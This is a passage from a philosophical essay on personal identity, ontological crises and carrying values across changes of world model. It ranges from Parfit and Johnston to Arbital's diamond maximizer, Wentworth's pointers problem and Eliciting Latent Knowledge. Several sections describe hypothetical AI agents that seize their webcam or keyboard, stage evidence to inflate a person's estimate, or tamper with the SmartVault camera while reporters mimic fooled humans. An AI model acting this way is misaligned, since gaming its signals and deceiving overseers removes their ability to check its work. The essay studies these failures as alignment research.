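The philosopher Mark Johnston named this the "argument from below" and opposed it with an "argument from above", on which a fact that is trivial in itself can matter because of the larger fact it helps make up. The order of the surgery would matter a great deal if it determined whether someone lived or died. Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*, points out that this leaves Parfit with more to prove, because someone who is sure that identity matters can conclude that the surgical difference was not trivial, rather than start from its triviality and conclude that identity does not matter.

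Johnston's *Human Concerns Without Superlative Selves* (1997) also contains a more damaging objection. If physicalism is true, every fact consists in facts about fundamental particles. Nobody thinks that the position of an electron matters in itself, so step 2 would imply that nothing matters, including pain and the memories that Parfit wanted to put in the place of identity. Johnston concluded that step 2 is false, not that nothing matters. Parfit's answer appeared two years before the essay because the book containing the essay was delayed, as *Review of Dancy* (1999) explains.

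In that answer, Parfit limits step 2 to cases in which the higher-level fact is merely conceptual, meaning that someone who knew the lower-level facts and understood the words could work it out. The copse passes this test, but not everything about a person can be worked out from the physics of their particles and a command of English. Parfit illustrates the difference with two questions about pain. A patient who asks whether a treatment will hurt wants to know what will happen, and the answer matters. A traveller who already expects to be seasick on a Channel crossing, and wonders whether seasickness counts as "pain", is asking about a word, and the answer makes no difference to how bad the crossing will be.

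In *Surviving Death* (2010), Johnston objected that concepts alone cannot show that persons consist in bodies and experiences. Parfit had rejected souls for lack of evidence, and had said that good evidence of reincarnation would have supported them. Hidalgo (2024), in *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism*, thinks the objection defeats Parfit's answer. It seems less decisive, because Parfit applied his test only to people with no false beliefs about what persons are. Evidence could first rule out souls, and concepts could then show that persons consist in bodies and experiences.

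A greater difficulty is that the test depends on how much someone can work out. Nobody can infer a headache from a list of particle positions, but it is unclear whether the list lacks information or the calculation is too hard. If the calculation is too hard, every fact about people becomes conceptual for an agent with enough computing power, and Johnston's objection returns.

Hidalgo's own solution comes from Buddhist philosophy as Mark Siderits interprets it. On this account, wholes such as laptops and persons are useful fictions, and only their simplest constituents ultimately exist. Those constituents include particular feelings, such as painfulness. The reduction therefore ends in something that matters, so nihilism does not follow. The solution is hard to accept because it requires both that persons do not ultimately exist and that pain has no parts. Anyone who thinks a pain consists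 in the activity of many neurons will reject the second claim.

The four-molecule room suggests a simpler way to resist nihilism. Suppose a warm room is worth 1 and a cold room 0, and each fast molecule has a fixed worth, *a*. A room with two fast molecules is cold, so 2*a* = 0 and *a* = 0. But then a room with three fast molecules is also worth 0, when it should be worth 1. No fixed value per molecule works, but a utility function defined over all four molecules together can assign both values. So the worthlessness of single particles is no evidence that their arrangement is worthless. This doesn't answer Parfit on personal identity, though, because he considered the whole arrangement of surgical steps and still found nothing in it to care about.

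### Rescuing the utility function

Some people feel something like Johnston's imagined nihilism when they first learn physics. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explores this feeling in the Arbital entry *Rescuing the utility function*. He imagines that humans value warmth for its own sake, as they value the real happiness of their friends. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. People picture the moving particles and feel no warmth. Some despair, concluding that heat does not exist and that their sensation of it was an illusion. Others reply that heat exists and is made of moving particles, so their baths are still as hot as before.

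Yudkowsky recommends the second reaction. His rule is that if X turns out to be composed of Y, people should by default feel about Y as they felt about X. Someone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter should still prefer it. He explains the despair by saying that emotions respond automatically to the mental pictures people are born with, and not to those learned from a textbook. He compares the news about heat to the announcement that there are no socks, only threads woven into the shape of a sock. Nobody panics at this, because anyone can see how the threads make up the sock.

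This rule and the argument from below move value in opposite directions:

Rescue: new value of Y = old value of X

Argument from below: new value of X = value of Y, judged on its own

Parfit and Arbital conflict over free will. Parfit considers someone who becomes convinced that a "free" choice is just one whose causes nobody has discovered yet. If whether the causes have been discovered is too trivial to decide who deserves punishment, then on his argument freedom is irrelevant to punishment too. Arbital lists moral responsibility among the things to rescue, by finding the best way to fit it into a world where choices have causes. In an interview with the journal *Cogito*, Parfit (1995) said that metaphysics should affect people's attitudes on such subjects, and rejected the view that facts don't constrain what people can care about.

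Parfit's method requires someone who can judge Y independently. Some people do this when they ask themselves whether they care that a permanently unconscious body's heart is beating, and then write living wills that tell doctors to let it stop. A machine that values only warmth has no values that apply to particles. If its designer told it to judge the particles on their own, it would give them a value of zero, and then give warmth zero as well. Of the two methods, only rescue would leave such a machine with a goal. For a person with many other values, Parfit's argument from below is more useful, because it can show that a concern rested only on a word.

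Yudkowsky presents the rule as a norm, not a description of what agents do. He points out that the despairing reaction also contains a norm, roughly that only things basic to physics are worth having. But he concedes that consistency doesn't determine which norm is right. A confused agent, which values warmth and doesn't know what to make of the particles, can reach a stable state either by coming to value the disordered motion of particles or by losing its feelings about warmth. Neither resulting agent would want to become the other. Yudkowsky can only appeal to the intuitions of people who are still confused, and suggest that it isn't very sensible to end up valuing nothing. So making an agent more coherent doesn't guarantee that its goal will survive a change of world model.

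The rule also leaves open how much to rescue. Suppose someone believed the old theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, and held that this fluid was what made warmth good. When they learn that heat is the motion of particles, they can go back to their original feelings about warmth and attach those to the moving particles, instead of looking for the nearest thing to caloric, such as electricity. Going back is attractive when a moral theory grew out of a factual mistake, but it can lose something valuable. Yudkowsky notes that the Christian belief that souls are created equal played an important part in the rise of opposition to slavery. Someone who gave up that belief and started again from the feelings babies are born with might never get back to equal rights. He does not say how far back to go.

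### Chilli peppers, carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Heat is an easy case because all the warm things in the story turn out to share one property. Arbital describes a harder case, in which people had also valued the heat of chilli peppers and thought it was the same thing as the heat of a fire. They could decide that there are two kinds of valuable heat, or that chilli was never what they wanted. Capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, activates a receptor on nerve cells that also responds to painfully high temperatures. This biological fact doesn't settle the question, because a correct description of nerves groups chillies with fires, while an equally correct description of moving particles separates them.

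Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives the example of an agent that values diamonds, which it understands as carbon atoms bonded to other carbon atoms. The agent then discovers that atoms have nuclei and that carbon comes in more than one form. Nearly all carbon is carbon-12, whose nucleus has six protons and six neutrons. Carbon-14 has the same six protons and forms the same bonds, but its two extra neutrons make it heavier. Suppose all the diamonds the agent has seen were pure carbon-12, and a particular one is worth 1. How much is a carbon-14 diamond with the same number of atoms worth?

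| What "amount of diamond" comes to mean | Value of the carbon-14 diamond |
|---|---|
| Number of bonded atoms with six protons | 1 |
| Weight of bonded atoms with six protons | 14/12, or about 1.17 |
| Number of bonded atoms of the familiar kind, carbon-12 | 0 |

These three definitions ranked every diamond the agent had encountered the same way, but now they lead to different actions. An agent that went by weight would seek out carbon-14, and one that counted only carbon-12 would discard it. Carbon-14 is also radioactive, and half of any sample turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, so the agent would have to decide whether it cares how long its diamonds last. Learning more physics won't help it choose, because it already knows everything relevant about carbon-14.

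To carry its goal over to the new model, the agent needs a function σ, like the one for the four-molecule room, that maps each detailed state to its old description. It is clear how σ should treat ordinary diamonds, but the dispute over carbon-14 is about whether σ maps it to "carbon". Whoever finishes defining σ decides how much carbon-14 is worth, even if they think they are only translating.

Arbital argues that people face the same choice over chimpanzees. Human values developed around whole people, who usually had all the normal human mental abilities. Once people analyse a mind into parts, they notice creatures that have only some of them. Chimpanzees have a smaller frontal cortex than humans, and they can plan and show empathy, but they lack recursive language, the ability to build phrases inside phrases without limit. Even if scientists agreed on all of this, anyone who redefines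 "person" as a list of mental parts would still have to decide how large a cortex is large enough and whether language is essential, and their answers would determine whether chimpanzees count as people.

A definition that excludes chimpanzees because they lack recursive language also excludes newborn babies. A definition that gives partial credit for each ability would include both, but it would also give some adults more credit than others, which most people who believe in equal rights would reject. So people bring in other considerations, such as what a baby will become or whose child it is, and the translation then draws on a large part of their morality.

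Arbital suggests first working out how an agent should redefine "carbon" if carbon-12 were the only kind, and then how it should recognize borderline cases and ask about them. This seems sensible, since the first step covers most of what an agent will meet. A commenter on the entry doubted that the problem was as deep as it looked, arguing that whatever method first taught the agent what a word refers to could teach it again after its model of physics changed. That is a good reason not to write the definition of diamond into the agent by hand. But an agent that learned "diamond" from examples of carbon-12 would relearn it from the same examples, which don't show whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts.

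### Theories of consciousness as claims about level

Parfit made an important exception for consciousness. Scientists might know everything about the behaviour and nervous system of an insect that wriggles after an injury. Parfit found it incredible that whether the insect was in great pain could then be a merely verbal question. If he was right, a goal about welfare has to depend on a fact and not a convention, and its author needs to know at which level of description that fact is found.

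Kowalczyk gives an example that supports looking for value at a low level. Suppose pain turned out to be the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. A-delta fibres are similar but slightly thicker, because they have a coating of myelin. Kowalczyk thinks that after such a discovery, people would conclude that this seemingly unimportant coating mattered. An agent that had dismissed the coating as a detail could not tell which creatures were suffering.

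Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, goes further and holds that physics determines the level. On this theory, a system is conscious to the extent that it has causal power over itself as a whole, beyond the power of its parts taken separately. One can describe a brain in terms of molecules, neurons or groups of neurons, and over milliseconds or seconds. The theory holds that consciousness exists only at the level and timescale where this causal power is greatest, regardless of which description an observer finds convenient.

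It may seem impossible for a coarse description to have more causal power than the detailed one it summarizes. In 2013 Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi showed how it can happen, using a simpler measure called effective information. To calculate it, one puts a system into each of its states equally often and asks how many bits of information the next state gives about the starting state. Take a system with states A, B, C and D. From A, B or C it moves at random to A, B or C, and from D it always stays at D. The four next states are equally common, which makes 2 bits of variety, but three-quarters of the time the system is choosing at random among three options. The effective information is therefore

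2 − ¾ × log₂3 ≈ 0.81 bits

Grouping A, B and C into a single state leaves the system with two states, each of which always leads to itself, so the effective information is exactly 1 bit. The grouping has removed more noise than information. Integrated information is harder to calculate, but it can also be highest at a coarse level of description.

A welfare goal based on this theory would have to refer to physical causal structure, so two machines running the same program could differ completely in how much they mattered. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch concluded that an ordinary digital computer running an exact simulation of a human brain would have almost no consciousness, so an agent with this goal would ignore the simulated person's pleas for help. The agent might also value systems that do nothing intelligent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2014 that, according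 to the theory, a large enough grid of simple logic gates would be more conscious than a human being, and Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. The agent would still need to know which conscious states are pleasant and which are painful, because the amount of consciousness doesn't determine that.

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. A functionalist's welfare goal would refer to the organization of a mind, and would cover a simulated person as fully as a biological one. David Chalmers, who is not a functionalist in the strictest sense, argued in 1995 that the material is irrelevant, using a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. If experience depended on the material, it would have to fade or vanish at some point, while the person kept sincerely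 reporting that everything looked as vivid as before. Chalmers found this very implausible. Supporters of integrated information theory are less persuaded, since they already accept that two systems can behave alike but differ in what they experience.

Functionalism leaves open whether a copy of a mind must match the original neuron by neuron or only in how it responds to things like injury and praise. Block described the difficulty in 1978. Under a loose standard, systems that seem to have no mind would count as having one, such as the population of China exchanging radio messages in the pattern of a brain, while a strict standard would rule out pain in any creature built differently from humans. Two functionalists with different standards could therefore give an agent incompatible instructions about how to treat an octopus.

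Experimental evidence does not yet help much in choosing between these goals. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, published tests of integrated information theory and a rival theory on 256 people, and the results contradicted some important predictions of both. But the tests examined which regions of the brain are active during an experience, and for how long. They did not compare grains of description or include non-human subjects.

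### Whether people have a method for such cases

In *Ontological crisis in humans* (2012), the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how people cope with ontological crises. Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around a house. Its utility function takes a list of everyday objects as input. A prankster replaces the robot's world model with one based on particle physics. The utility function no longer receives the kind of input it was written for, and the robot crashes.

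According to Dai, people don't crash because they never complete the upgrade. They keep an everyday model that contains themselves, other people and "dumb matter", and add formulas from physics when these are useful. Dai calls this rather clever, because nobody has to decide which patterns of particles amount to pain. But it avoids the problem, and Dai doubts that it will keep working if minds can have vast numbers of copies or merge into groups with no clear boundaries.

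A method that people had already used successfully would be encouraging, but the usual example is disputed. The LessWrong reference entry *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human case. Dai replies that this is a small change, since the new model is the old one with the number of gods set to zero. That is a fair comparison of the models, but the effect on a person's goals can be much larger. Someone whose goals were all to obey God would have none left after losing their faith.

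Dai also doubts Yudkowsky's assurance that new theories should leave values looking normal. Evolution assembled human world models piecemeal, and many people dislike arbitrary moral boundaries, so there may be no translation of human values into physics that is principled enough to satisfy them. A commenter argued instead that far too many translations are possible. The two views are compatible, since there are at least three ways to extend "amount of diamond" to carbon-14, and possibly none that an agent would recognize as the right one.

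Another commenter thought that people already have a method. The world produces a person's everyday picture of it, the person judges the picture, and combining the two steps gives a judgement about the world at any level of description. This is translation by σ again, and it works wherever the everyday picture gives an answer. In *When is a fetus or baby capable of feeling pain*, an exchange beneath the essay, a further commenter saw no problem to solve, writing that the moral weight of pain rises on a sliding scale between a cluster of cells and a newborn baby, and that few people seem to be in crisis about it. This shows that people can live without a precise answer, but an agent that had to weigh a foetus's pain against a risk to its mother would need to know where on the scale the foetus was.

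If people could be copied, this question would be harder to leave unanswered. One reader of Dai's essay mentioned that minds running on computers would create a difficulty for anyone who wants everybody's views to count equally. If a woman could make 999 copies of herself the night before an election, a rule of one vote per person might give her and her copies 1,000 votes in total, or only one. The people who wrote the rule cannot have meant either, because no voter had ever had a copy.

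## Thought experiments about idealised agents

In the puzzles about copied voters and patients with replaced brains, readers consider what they would care about. AI researchers have also used thought experiments that depend less on intuition, in which they specify an agent's program, assume the agent has unlimited computing power, and work out what it would do. In the best-known example, the agent's only goal is to make diamonds.

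### An agent that makes diamonds

In an Arbital entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky poses the problem of writing a program for an agent that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. He chose diamond because its amount seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. He also assumes that the agent runs on a computer that nothing outside can disturb, and that it never meets another agent like itself. These simplifications remove most of the difficulties of building a safe AI, including describing human values, so if the agent still fails to make diamonds, the likely cause is the connection between its goal and its world model.

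The programmers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since physicists might one day find something more basic than quarks. Or they may know exactly what diamonds are but be unable to find them among the ones and zeroes of the agent's model. Yudkowsky expects real programmers to meet the second problem first, because an agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics.

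### Why a sequence predictor has no place for diamonds

AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is the standard example of an agent with unlimited computing power. It receives sensory data and rewards, and outputs actions. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that take its actions as input and predict its sensory data and rewards. It gives more weight to shorter programs, drops those that predict wrongly, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

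Suppose a programmer wants AIXI to maximize diamonds instead of reward. If AIXI's input comes from a webcam, the programmer knows what the output of each program AIXI uses to predict that input means, because every bit predicts a bit from the webcam. But nothing determines what the program's internal states mean. If the webcam sends a 1 whenever there is a diamond on a table, and has so far sent only 1s, one program might keep track of the diamond's position and calculate the image from it. A much shorter program prints 1 forever. Both have predicted every bit correctly, but the shorter one has no representation of a diamond that AIXI could count.

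In Yudkowsky's own, more extravagant example, a program might predict AIXI's data by simulating a universe in which a superintelligent civilization evolves and sets out to predict that data. A utility function for diamonds would have to locate this civilization, decode its thoughts and identify a concept resembling "diamond". It would also depend on the civilization having already worked out how much diamond there was in AIXI's surroundings.

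The programmer could instead reward AIXI for webcam pictures of diamonds. AIXI would then do best by building a machine to seize its webcam and show it such pictures, just as an agent with a thermometer goal does best by lighting a match. Hibbard proposed to prevent this kind of cheating by computing utility from the agent's model of its environment. This requires a model whose parts someone can identify, and AIXI's hypotheses may have no such parts.

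### The agent that believes only in atoms

The programmer could instead restrict the agent to hypotheses in which diamonds are easy to find. Yudkowsky imagines programmers in about 1900 who know about atoms but not about nuclei or quantum mechanics. They build *AIXI-atomic*, which considers only simulated universes of classical atoms. Each simulated atom has a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 atoms, and it applies to any future the agent can consider.

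The thought experiment assumes away some of the difficulties these programmers would face. Their atomic physics reproduces everything they have observed so far, though it may need some odd special rules. AIXI-atomic can also identify its own computer in each simulated universe and determine how light striking the simulated webcam becomes data.

The agent then sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. The common-sense conclusion is that a carbon atom is really a nucleus of six protons surrounded by electrons, and that the agent should carry on making diamonds. Rescuing the utility function, which means valuing the parts as one valued the whole, would support this. But AIXI-atomic cannot match carbon to nuclei, because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. It has to find some arrangement of classical atoms that would make its webcam show quantum results. The simplest is probably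 an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the pictures to the webcam.

On this hypothesis, the mountains and mines that the agent sees are only data in the enormous computer, and their carbon is not type-6 carbon. The only real diamonds are in the universe outside the simulation, so AIXI-atomic tries to increase the amount of diamond there. Yudkowsky says it is not obvious what this would lead the agent to do. It might, for example, try to influence whoever built the computer.

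Adding the true physics to the list of hypotheses would not be enough to correct this. Suppose the agent can now consider quantum universes, but its utility function finds no type-6 atoms in them and returns 0. Its expected utility for an action is then

P(quantum) × 0 + P(atomic) × (expected diamond in the atomic universe)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent is 99.9999% sure that the world is quantum. Plan A would turn a mountain into diamond if the world is quantum, but would do nothing in an atomic universe outside. Plan B would leave the mountain alone and, if the atomic hypothesis is true, add one bonded carbon atom to the universe outside. Plan A has an expected utility of 0 and plan B of 0.000001, so the agent chooses plan B, just as it would if it had ruled out quantum physics, even though it is almost certain of the right physics.

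Wei Dai's change-collecting robot crashed when its utility function received the wrong kind of input, which its owner would have noticed. AIXI-atomic keeps planning, so its failure is easier to miss. Programmers today could avoid this particular failure by writing quantum fields into the agent instead of atoms, but physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and further discoveries may cause the same problem again.

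### Remedies and their weak points

A less drastic restriction would require hypotheses to be written in a language that programmers can read, without fixing the physics in advance. Arbital's example is the dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows showing how each affects others over time. These networks can probably represent any computer with limited memory, so the agent would lose little predictive power. They also let a programmer refer to "the cause of this picture", which is impossible with AIXI's programs. But a network might predict the world best by simulating some other program, and the diamonds would then be hidden inside that program. AIXI-atomic's hypotheses were readable at the level of atoms, but its best theory still put everything it could see inside a computer made of those atoms.

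If the language is readable, the programmers can search for something that fits a description of diamond each time the agent changes its model. They might look for a thing made of six each of three kinds of particle, bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedron. But they have to guess how the model will represent carbon, and a model that describes fields might contain no separate particles to count. The description also has consequences the programmers may not have considered, such as excluding carbon-14, which has eight neutrons.

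Another approach is to collect pictures of diamonds and tell the agent that "diamond" means whatever caused them. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* illustrates the problem with this approach using an agent that has to put a strawberry on a pedestal. During training, one person puts objects on the pedestal and a second person presses a button on seeing a strawberry there. The causes of the button press run from the farm to the strawberry to the second person's belief to their finger. The designers mean the strawberry, but causes nearer the button explain the button presses better.

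Suppose that among 1,000 training scenes, a plastic strawberry fools the second person twice, and once they slip on a banana peel and hit the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. The agent could learn any of these concepts:

| Concept | Labels it gets right |
|---|---|
| A strawberry on the pedestal | 997 |
| Something the second person takes for a strawberry | 999 |
| Anything that gets the button pressed | 1,000 |

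An agent that understands people and buttons well enough will therefore prefer the wrong concept. Experiments would only make it more confident, because if it tests its theory by pressing the button itself, the label comes back positive. Designers could forbid any reference to the second person in the concept, but the agent might then learn some very complicated property of the object that amounts to "would fool the second person". Arbital suggests limiting how complicated the strawberry concept can become once the agent has learned it well, and treats the whole problem as one machine learning might overcome.

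An agent could perhaps ask its programmers when it is unsure, but it would need to know who they are. If it defines a programmer in terms of carbon atoms and its model of the world contains only quantum fields, it may find nobody who fits the definition. If the definition is "whatever sends messages through this keyboard", the agent can take over the keyboard and send the messages itself. Asking is more promising for an agent that changes its model slowly, because the programmers could inspect each change and correct the definitions before the agent acted on them. Yudkowsky thinks the problem may be avoidable in practice for a system whose representation is known and unlikely to change suddenly.

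The remaining remedy is a multi-level world model. A practical agent would think about wings when designing an aeroplane, atoms when doing chemistry, and nuclei when building a reactor. If its goal referred to diamond at a higher level, as a hard and sparkling stone, the goal might still apply if the levels below changed. When Yudkowsky wrote, nobody had proposed a way of doing probability theory with such models, even for an agent with infinite computing power. He suggested starting with a two-level model of a half adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits. The agent should be able to reason about the addition while working out only some of the circuit's details, and to revise its beliefs about both as evidence arrived.

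It is unclear how far levels of description alone would help. In the comments on *a sketch of a value learning sovereign*, an essay on how an AI might learn human values, one reader argued that much human knowledge does not consist of facts about the world at any degree of coarse-graining. The essay's author agreed that coarse-graining would not be enough, and hoped for models in which high-level facts need not be functions of low-level ones. A high-level concept may also be too loose. If an agent defined diamond as something hard and sparkling, it could make cubic zirconia instead, and would need the lower-level description to see its mistake.

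### Christiano's objection

The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected, in the comments on the Arbital entry, that the whole difficulty comes from using diamond as the example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and say which part of it is diamond. Everyone agrees that this is hopeless for human values, and Christiano thought it almost as obviously hopeless for diamonds. He suggested that whatever taught an agent a word could teach it again after its beliefs about physics changed, though he thought it more likely that its beliefs about the word would change along with them. He added that Nick Bostrom had independently made the same objection, and that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, when pressed, gave a subtler justification that none of them seemed to have published.

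The objection succeeds against AIXI-atomic. That agent goes wrong because its designers prevented it from considering the true physics and fixed the meaning of "carbon" in advance. Chemists were under neither restriction, and they kept using the word "carbon" after physicists discovered the nucleus.

But Christiano conceded that there does seem to be a real problem in "getting agents to actually care about stuff in the real world", though he thought the diamond maximizer was a strange way to describe or attack it. In the strawberry example, this problem can arise even though the agent learns its goal from experience, as Christiano recommends, and nobody has written a definition of "strawberry" into it. The agent can still end up with a goal about the button, and if it later changes its theory of physics, the same learning method will teach it that goal again.

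The reader who criticized *a sketch of a value learning sovereign* also disagreed with its author about how to do research. The reader argued that any complete method of learning human values will have to deal with changes of ontology anyway, so a special solution for diamonds would contribute little. The author thought a few researchers might produce useful models of diamond-making within a few years, and that these would help with concrete physical tasks even if they did not extend to human values.

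### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth drops the exotic physics and considers an ordinary agent that stands in for a human being. Its world model is a network of variables, X, linked by cause and effect. It chooses the action A that maximizes

E[u(X) | do(A)]

which is its expected utility given that it performs A. Most of the variables are latent, including the people, trees and cars on which its utility depends.

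An idealised agent can value things that it never thinks about. If its utility is a sum of separate terms and a decision affects only the third, the agent can compare its options using that term alone. This is how people can care about the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever calculating it. So nobody could learn how much they care by watching their choices, since none of those choices affects the stranger.

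The difference between utility and expected utility matters when someone else tries to help. Suppose a woman wants a distant cousin to be happy, but will only ever see a photograph of him. She thinks he is equally likely to be happy or unhappy. The probability that he smiles in the photograph is 90% if he is happy and 20% if he is unhappy. If she sees a smile, her estimate of the probability that he is happy rises from 50% to about 82%. An AI that maximized her estimate would arrange for a smile in the photograph, which would not make the cousin happier. If she knew that the AI had staged the smile, her estimate would return to 50%.

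In Wentworth's grimmer version, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world a genocide is taking place in a remote country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. If mass graves appear in a few pictures taken from the news, the AI may conclude that the person mainly wants genocides to stay out of the news. Asking the person to rank the AI's actions instead would not solve this, because the person cannot foresee all the consequences. Some actions may not even fit the person's world model, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted a medieval person's.

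The AI should aim at the real values of the latent variables, not at anyone's estimate of them. But some of these variables may have no real values. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts would not be satisfied by merely believing that ghosts are happy. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what the AI should do for this person.

People value high-level things such as friends and trees, and do not directly care about molecules. They want the things they value to be real, but they can be wrong about which high-level things exist. These three claims are each plausible alone but hard to reconcile. In the standard theory, a utility function takes a state of the world as its input, but here the input is a part of someone's model that may correspond to nothing in the world. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory of decision changes what a utility function applies to, but it does not determine what "ghost"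 refers to. Wentworth's *pointers problem* is to find out which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a given model, and what "correspond" means.

Ghosts are an extreme case, and Wentworth expects at least some variables to have clear counterparts. For example, "tree" picks out a pattern that occurs in many places, and an alien with a very different world model could notice that examining one tree tells it something about others. The definition of a natural latent is an attempt to say precisely when this happens.

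### Why neither model is enough

An AI helping someone could plan with that person's world model or with its own. Suppose a man who believes in medieval medicine wants the four humours in his daughter's body to be in balance, and she has a fever. In his model, bleeding her would restore the balance, so an AI that plans with his model bleeds her and makes her worse. The AI's own model contains infections and antibiotics but no humours, so his goal has no meaning in it. As *The Pointers Problem* explains, the human's model may predict badly, while the AI's model may lack the variables that the human's goal refers to.

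Planning with the human's model can still be useful. *a sketch of a value learning sovereign* points out that an AI could search for plans better than the person can. For example, it could solve a logic puzzle whose solution the person could check but would never have found. However, it couldn't use any fact that the person doesn't know.

To use its own better predictions, the AI needs a translation. The same essay supposes a function φ that takes each possible history ω in the AI's model and gives the probabilities that it matches various histories in the human's. The AI's utility function is then

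U_AI(ω) = E[U_H(φ(ω))]

where U_H is the human's utility function. If φ gives an 80% probability that a girl who has recovered from an infection has balanced humours, and the father values balance at 1 and imbalance at 0, the AI values her recovery at 0.8. This is sensible, but only because φ has connected recovery to humours, and the formula does not explain how to find φ.

A later review of *The Pointers Problem* approaches this by treating the person as someone still learning. The person starts with a loose model that leaves many details open. Every detailed hypothesis they later consider comes with a function ι that maps it back to the loose model and carries values across as σ did in the four-molecule room. This gives the person a definite goal before they know which hypothesis is true. But the loose model never changes, so someone whose model includes ghosts can learn that the number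 of ghosts is zero, but cannot decide that "ghost" was a confused idea and replace it.

### Demski's clarifications

In a follow-up also called *The Pointers Problem*, Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, separated four problems that he thought readers were confusing. First, people can't evaluate options well enough for an AI simply to maximize their evaluations, as the example of the unseen genocide shows. Second, nobody can write out human values in full, so a small amount of information has to direct the AI towards them. Third, behaviour alone does not reveal values, because the same actions fit many combinations of values and mistakes. The fourth, *ontology mismatch*, would exist even if the AI knew someone's values exactly, because those values would be written in terms that its model lacks.

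Demski's example of a mismatch is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes its symptoms. Many psychologists think there is no such condition, only a set of problems that reinforce one another, as when poor sleep worsens mood and low mood worsens sleep. Suppose people could not grasp this more detailed account but wanted to be rid of depression. An AI that knew the details would have no variable called "depression" to reduce. It would be a mistake for the AI to convince people that their depression had gone, or to adopt their crude model and give them poor treatment as a result.

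Demski doubts that the AI should look for the best available translation, because there may not be a good one. He suggests starting from the patient's point of view. People can believe that someone else understands depression better than they do, such as a psychiatrist who won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. They can likewise come to believe that an AI can judge how depressed someone is more accurately than they can. The AI should therefore pursue people's values using the models that, by people's own standards, best track what they care about. This makes the AI answerable to human standards without limiting it to human knowledge. The approach still depends on people being able to tell a good expert from a persuasive fraud.

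The proposal also clarifies the ghost example. Demski imagines someone whose whole morality, including the reasons for honesty and for not murdering relatives, rests on keeping ancestral ghosts happy. If the ghosts don't exist, the AI can't simply ignore them and serve the person's other values, because every value depends on the ghosts. The AI could still help if the person's beliefs include how they would respond to learning that the ghosts don't exist, since it could act on that response. The case is harder if the person would not trust their first reaction and would want to think carefully before deciding what still mattered. The AI would then have to help with the philosophy before it could help with anything else. A commenter on the essay added that people who burn incense for ghosts may also be following custom, or may like incense, so some of their values may remain without the ghosts.

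### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano had called the diamond maximizer a strange way to attack the problem, but he later worked on a version that also involves a diamond. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a building called the SmartVault, where an AI only has to keep a diamond from being stolen. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the sequence whose video looks best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. The AI might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look perfect.

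In such a case the AI has the information that people need, because it must somehow represent the tampering to predict the video correctly. Christiano and his colleagues propose training a second component, the *reporter*, to read the AI's internal calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They assume, for simplicity, that the AI and the humans each reason with a network of variables. The human network might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The AI's network might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. A good reporter finds the point where the diamond is and works out which value of the human variable it corresponds to.

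This reporter is the *direct translator*. The alternative is the *human simulator*, which takes the predicted video and works out what a person would believe after watching it. People can only supply reliable training answers for cases they understand, and in those cases the two reporters agree:

| What happens | Used in training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | Yes | "In the room" | "In the room" |
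| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | "Not in the room" | "Not in the room" |
| A thief leaves a fake that no human could detect | No | "Not in the room" | "In the room" |

Training therefore gives no reason to prefer the direct translator. If people make mistakes in their answers, training favours the human simulator because it copies those mistakes. Similarly, the button explained the strawberry labels better than the strawberry did.

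Christiano and colleagues test possible solutions by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" tries to describe a case in which it would fail. For instance, the builder might have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results truthfully. If the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses, the operator knows which one they used, but an observer may not think of it. The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates an extremely thorough observer who checks all hundred. This reporter gets every training case right, but it would miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

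The builder can respond by using other AI systems to teach people more science. But training an AI to explain what the SmartVault has learned might cost far more than training the SmartVault. Or people could adopt whichever network of variables predicts the videos best, but that network might have no variable for "diamond", so they could not answer the question.

Other proposals penalize the bad reporter for how it works instead of correcting its answers. One penalizes complexity, because the human simulator has to contain a model of a whole person. But this rule would favour the human simulator if the AI's network were large enough, since the translator needs a longer dictionary as the network grows and the human simulator does not. Another rule rewards reporters for answering early in the AI's calculation, before it has worked out what the video will show. This fails if a robber disables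 the camera before deciding whether to take the diamond, because the AI can then predict that people will believe the diamond is safe before it can predict whether it will be.

Christiano and his colleagues thought that penalties for slow computation, perhaps combined with checks for consistency between answers, might still solve the problem. They also limited the problem to plain questions, which set aside the puzzle about ghosts. It is clear what it means for the diamond to have left the room, so if it has left, a reporter's answer that it is still there is wrong.

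### How much a counterexample can establish

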